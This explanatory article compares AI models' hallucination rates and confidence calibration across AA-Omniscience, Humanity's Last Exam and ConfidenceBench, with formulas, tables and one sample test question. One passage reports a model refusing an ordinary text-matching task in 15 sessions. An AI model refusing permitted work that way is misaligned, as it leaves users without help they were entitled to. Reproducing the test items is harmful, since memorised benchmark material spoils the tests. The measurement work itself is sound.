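Between late 2025 and late 2026, two public leaderboards and one smaller study tested enough models on the same questions to compare generations. The AA-Omniscience leaderboard measures how often a model guesses when it could abstain. The other two tests, Humanity's Last Exam and ConfidenceBench, require models to state their confidence as a percentage with every answer.

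### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. An automated system wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources and removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. The questions cover 42 subjects in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models get no documents or search tool. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

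One question asks for the heat content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of answers in these four categories, the two main measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

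A model that gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10 has a net score of 30. Its hallucination rate is 75%, because it answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, on 30 of the 40 questions it doesn't get right. Only a third of all the answers it gives are false.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose the same model learns the answers to five of the ten questions it used to decline. It now gets 65 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 5. The new version is better, but its hallucination rate has risen from 75% (30/40) to 86% (30/35). This has a small effect on the company's overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10% of the overall index and the share of failures that are not hallucinations another 5%. The old version would earn 7.25 of those 15 points and the better version 7.21.

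The rate also makes models that often decline to answer look better than they are. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues note that this net score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%.

Even an ideal model wouldn't have a rate of zero. Imagine one whose confidence is always accurate and is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the questions. If it answers whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, it gets $(1-t^2)/2$ of the questions right and $(1-t)^2/2$ wrong, so

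$$\text{net score} = 100\,t(1-t) \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{(1-t)^2}{1+t^2}$$

The net score, which loses one point for each wrong answer, is highest at $t = 0.5$, where it is 25 and the hallucination rate is 20%. A more cautious threshold of 0.75 cuts the rate to 4% but lowers the net score to 19, because the model also gives fewer right answers.

### Three families on the original questions

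The table follows three developers' large models on version 1.0 of the test. Most figures come from the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* as of 4 March 2026. The Opus 4.1 figures are from the launch, and those for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (September) are also from Artificial Analysis. "Right" and "wrong" are shares of all questions. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the net score, and the hallucination rate can be calculated from the same two numbers. Figures with "about" or "at most" are calculated this way. Brackets give the reasoning effort.

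| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2026 | 39% | 53% | 87% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| o3 | March 2026 | 38% | 54% | 87% | −15 |
| GPT-5 (high) | March 2026 | 41% | 49% | 82% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | March 2026 | 38% | 32% | 51% | 6 |
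| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | March 2026 | 44% | 45% | 80% | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | about 37% | about 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | at most 65% | at most 22% | at most 64% | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | March 2026 | 46% | 32% | 60% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | March 2026 | 46% | 33% | 61% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67% | about 24% | about 73% | 43 |

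Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the benchmark launched. Ten months later, the best models gave at least two right answers for every wrong one. Much of that gain came from greater knowledge. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro took first place with a net score of 13, mainly because its accuracy was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous accuracy leader. Gemini 3 Pro still guessed on nearly every question it couldn't answer.

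Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest case of a model changing only how often it abstains. It got almost exactly as many questions right as Gemini 3 Pro, but gave 22 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 40. OpenAI made a similar change between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which lowered accuracy by three points and wrong answers by 17 points, then reversed it in GPT-5.2. By April, GPT-5.5 guessed about as often as GPT-5 had. GPT-6 Astra must have abstained more than GPT-5.5, because it could not otherwise have reached a score of 44 with an accuracy of 65% or less.

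By contrast, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates at launch, and the company's later large models had higher ones. When Fable 5.1 couldn't answer a question correctly, it was more likely than Opus 4.1 to give a wrong answer instead of declining. But it gave fewer wrong answers overall, about 24 per 100 questions compared with 31, because it answered far more questions correctly. The higher hallucination rate isn't necessarily a sign of worse judgement, since the questions a stronger model still fails may be ones where its lack of knowledge is harder to detect.

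Other developers' models show how quickly the tendency to abstain can change. The hallucination rates of the Chinese company Z.ai's models fell from 95% for GLM-4.6 and 90% for GLM-4.7 to 34% for GLM-5. GLM-5 got 27% of the questions right, two points fewer than GLM-4.7, but its wrong answers fell from 64 per 100 questions to 25. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate in April 2026, at 17%, down from 64% for Grok 4. That improvement is less impressive because Grok 4.20 also got fewer questions right, about 32% at most, compared with 41% for Grok 4. The 32% limit follows from its hallucination rate and its net score, which was at most 20 because it was not among the three highest.

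### The setting can matter as much as the generation

Several models appear on the March leaderboard at more than one reasoning setting. Extended reasoning lowered the hallucination rate in six of seven Claude models, for instance from 76% to 61% in Opus 4.6 and from 66% to 46% in Sonnet 4.6. It also lowered GPT-5.1's rate from 90% to 51%. But GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61% without reasoning and 80% at its highest setting, and reasoning raised the rate of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 from 48% to 65%. GPT-5.2 therefore appears to guess much more than GPT-5.1 when both reason at length, but much less when neither does.

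GPT-5's hallucination rate rose as the model got better, from 76% at low reasoning effort to 82% at high effort. At high effort, it answered about 4.5 more questions per 100, and roughly 3.2 of those extra answers were right. Even with one point deducted per error, the extra answers raised its score overall.

These results also differ from those on SimpleQA, where GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 98%. On AA-Omniscience, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a rate of 59% and the November 2024 version 38%. The two tests use different questions, and the AA-Omniscience prompt also recommends abstaining. Its rates therefore measure how a model behaves when the prompt permits it to say "I don't know", which an ordinary user's prompt doesn't do explicitly.

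Differences of a point or two are unreliable because the grading changed as well. A language model grades the answers, and Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the grader to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, after the March and April figures and before those for Astra and Fable 5.1. The company reported that the switch had a small effect on its overall index. Rounding adds about three or four points of uncertainty to the calculated hallucination rates. Neither the new grader nor rounding could explain Gemini's drop from 91% to 50%, since both figures come from the same leaderboard.

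### Gemini 4 and a new set of questions

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which removed questions that had become too easy and kept the other 3,000. Most models score lower on it only because the questions are harder, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. The next table gives the v1.1 results as of 1 November.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
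|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | at most 66% | at most 19% | at most 57% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 49% | at most 5% | 4% | at most 46 |

Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 13 right answers for every wrong one, and Fable 5.1 gave about three. No earlier model in either table knew so much and guessed so little. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had guessed on nine tenths of the questions it didn't answer correctly, so Google's models went from one end of the scale to the other in two generations. The new questions can't explain a change of that size, because harder questions give a model more chances to guess, and Fable 5.1's guessing rate was about the same on both versions.

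Fable 5.1 still got nine more questions right per 100 than Carbon. It is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and Carbon is better if the penalty is larger. Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, but it got at least ten fewer questions right per 100 than Carbon and had a lower net score. It may be too cautious, like the ideal model with a threshold of 0.75, or it may have less factual knowledge.

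The Claude models ran with a fallback, so another model may have answered some of the questions. Developers do not seem to have raised their scores by training on the subset of questions that Artificial Analysis publishes. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

### Humanity's Last Exam

A model that abstains sensibly may still state poor percentages, and the best-known leaderboard for stated confidence is Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. The company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, collected questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts and kept 2,500 of them. Each model gives an answer and a confidence. The leaderboard then reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which resembles the expected calibration error (ECE) but squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

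$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

At launch in early 2025, every model had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80 points. By 24 November 2026, the leading model had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39 points. Higher accuracy alone could produce a drop in error of about this size, even if stated confidence stayed the same. For example, a model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 85 points when its accuracy is 5% and 40 points when its accuracy is 50%.

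To see how much of the fall this explains, one can add each model's root-mean-square error to its accuracy. The sum is an upper limit on the model's average confidence, because the error is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The table gives this limit for the top three models and for two groups of ten.

| Models on 24 November 2026 | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
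|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| Second | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| Third | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Ten highest-ranked with a published error (average) | 42.2% | 44 | 86% |
| Ten lowest-ranked (average) | 4.6% | 83 | 88% |

The average error fell from 83 points at the bottom of the leaderboard to 44 at the top, but the upper limit on average confidence fell only from 88% to 86%. Higher accuracy is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the difference in error. The stronger models' true average confidence could be further below the limit, because the gap is larger when a model's errors vary from bin to bin. Calibration may also have improved somewhat, but these figures give little evidence of it.

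The second-placed model is an exception, with an average confidence of at most 67%. The third-placed model had the same accuracy but a calibration error 31 points higher, so the difference must come from the confidence the two models stated. The lower error doesn't show that the second-placed model stated lower confidence when it was wrong, since a model that stated 67% confidence in every answer would have the same error. The fourth-placed model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, has an accuracy of 46.1% and no published calibration error.

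The launch figures also exaggerated how overconfident models were in general. The organisers accepted a question with a free-form answer only if several leading models of the time got it wrong, a selection effect that SimpleQA shares. The questions were not selected against later models in the same way, so those models would have scored somewhat higher even if they had known no more. But most of the progress is real. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a gain in accuracy of 30 percentage points in a single year.

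### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test is much smaller than the other two, but it includes several generations of the same families. They put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times. A quarter of the questions are unknowable ones like the colour of the kiosk in Madrid. The rest cover spatial puzzles, calculations and the exact wording of well-known texts, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*.

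The table gives the main results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues' study. The last column is $a(1-a)$, the Brier score that a model with accuracy $a$ would get if it stated $a$ as its confidence every time. A model whose confidence helps identify its errors should do better than this.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
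| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
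| GPT-5 (low effort) | 75% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 76% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| Human tester | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

Higher accuracy can't explain most of these improvements, as it might for the results on Humanity's Last Exam. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 but had a clearly better Brier score. Opus 4.6 was hardly more accurate than Opus 4.5, yet its ECE was half as large. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro share the best Brier score of any model, 0.103. Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Opus's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

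Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored worst in the study, below the older Gemini 2.5 models. Nearly all its confidence figures were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. It would have scored much better if it had given 55% every time.

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to standard improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.117, with almost no change in accuracy. Raising it again to high made no difference beyond the variation between runs. Mei and colleagues had found that reasoning models became more overconfident at higher effort settings, but GPT-5 did not, at least on these questions.

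ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that two models had lower Brier scores than the human tester. The difference was 0.002, far smaller than the variation between runs, and there was only one tester, who had a minute for each question and could use the internet. The tester's confidence was also more informative than any model's by the comparison in the last column. Part of this came from recognising the kind of question. Someone who stated the tester's average accuracy for each of the four kinds, from 92% on spatial puzzles to 28% on unknowable questions, would have scored 0.157. The tester's 0.105 therefore reflects real discrimination between questions of the same kind as well.

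The unknowable questions didn't work quite as intended. The better models mostly gave 25% as their confidence, which should be right, but they chose the correct option far more often than one time in four. Some options may have been easier to rule out than expected. This makes the models look slightly underconfident for a reason that has little to do with their judgement.

### Confidence that matches accuracy on average and identifies nothing

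A model's average confidence can look right even when its confidence in individual answers doesn't help show which are correct. Lee's October 2026 study, in which six models matched three short texts about happiness to their writers, gives an example. The first two columns below are for texts shown without context. The last is the correlation between confidence and being right in Lee's four matching conditions.

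| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within a percentage point of its accuracy, but it was no higher when the model was right than when it was wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 had a statistically significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, and it was weak. Fable 5 was also badly underconfident. The other five models' confidence didn't help identify which answers were right, and three of them were more confident when wrong than when right.

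With three texts, a single misleading one can produce a negative correlation between confidence and accuracy. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and most of the weaker models usually attributed it to an older writer. If they were also more confident about that text than about the others, their confidence would be higher when they were wrong, even if it matched their accuracy on the other texts. Lee also counted the three matches in a session as separate results, although one wrong match forces another, so the evidence for each correlation is weaker than it would be if the matches were independent.

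Lee's comparison of two OpenAI models released about two years apart is more robust because the differences are large. GPT-4o always gave an answer, and its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 60 points. GPT-5.6 Sol was far more accurate and stated lower confidence. It also refused to match the texts in 15 sessions, sometimes adding that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample. In 12 of those sessions, the prompt had said the texts came from a community-college exam. DeepSeek V4, a model of about the same age as GPT-5.6 Sol, never refused, so the change depends on the developer and doesn't come automatically with newer models.

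### Trends that hold and trends that reverse

Some models appear on both AA-Omniscience and ConfidenceBench, so readers can compare abstaining with stated confidence in the same model families. The AA-Omniscience figures for Claude Sonnet are for versions with extended reasoning.

| Successive models or settings | Hallucination rate | Net score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5, 4.6 | 29%, 47%, 46% | 0, 0, 12 | 0.251, 0.183, 0.145 |
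| Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 | 48%, 60%, 61% | 5, 13, 14 | 0.191, 0.149, 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 87%, 50% | −14, 33 | 0.213, 0.103 |
| GPT-5 at low, middle and high effort | 76%, 80%, 82% | −10, −10, −8 | 0.141, 0.117, 0.121 |

With each release, the models in both Claude families got better at rating their answers but abstained on a smaller share of the questions they couldn't answer. Reasoning models had shown the same pattern in 2025, but it is even clearer here because the models come from one developer and were released months apart. Only Gemini improved on both measures.

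The net score is the most consistent of the AA-Omniscience measures, although GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1. The hallucination rate can move by about 30 points in either direction between successive models, as it did from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and then to GPT-5.2. In 2026, predicting the next model's rate from the last two would have failed repeatedly.

Stated confidence improved in every full-size model family that ConfidenceBench covers, but most leading models still have calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam that are consistent with near-certainty. The kinds of question may explain the difference. ConfidenceBench mixes easy calculations with questions that nobody could answer without having been there, and a model can easily tell these apart. Expert-level problems lack such a clear difference, so to assign the right confidence to a long argument, the model has to notice a flaw in its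 own work. Users most need a warning in these cases because they can't find the flaw themselves.
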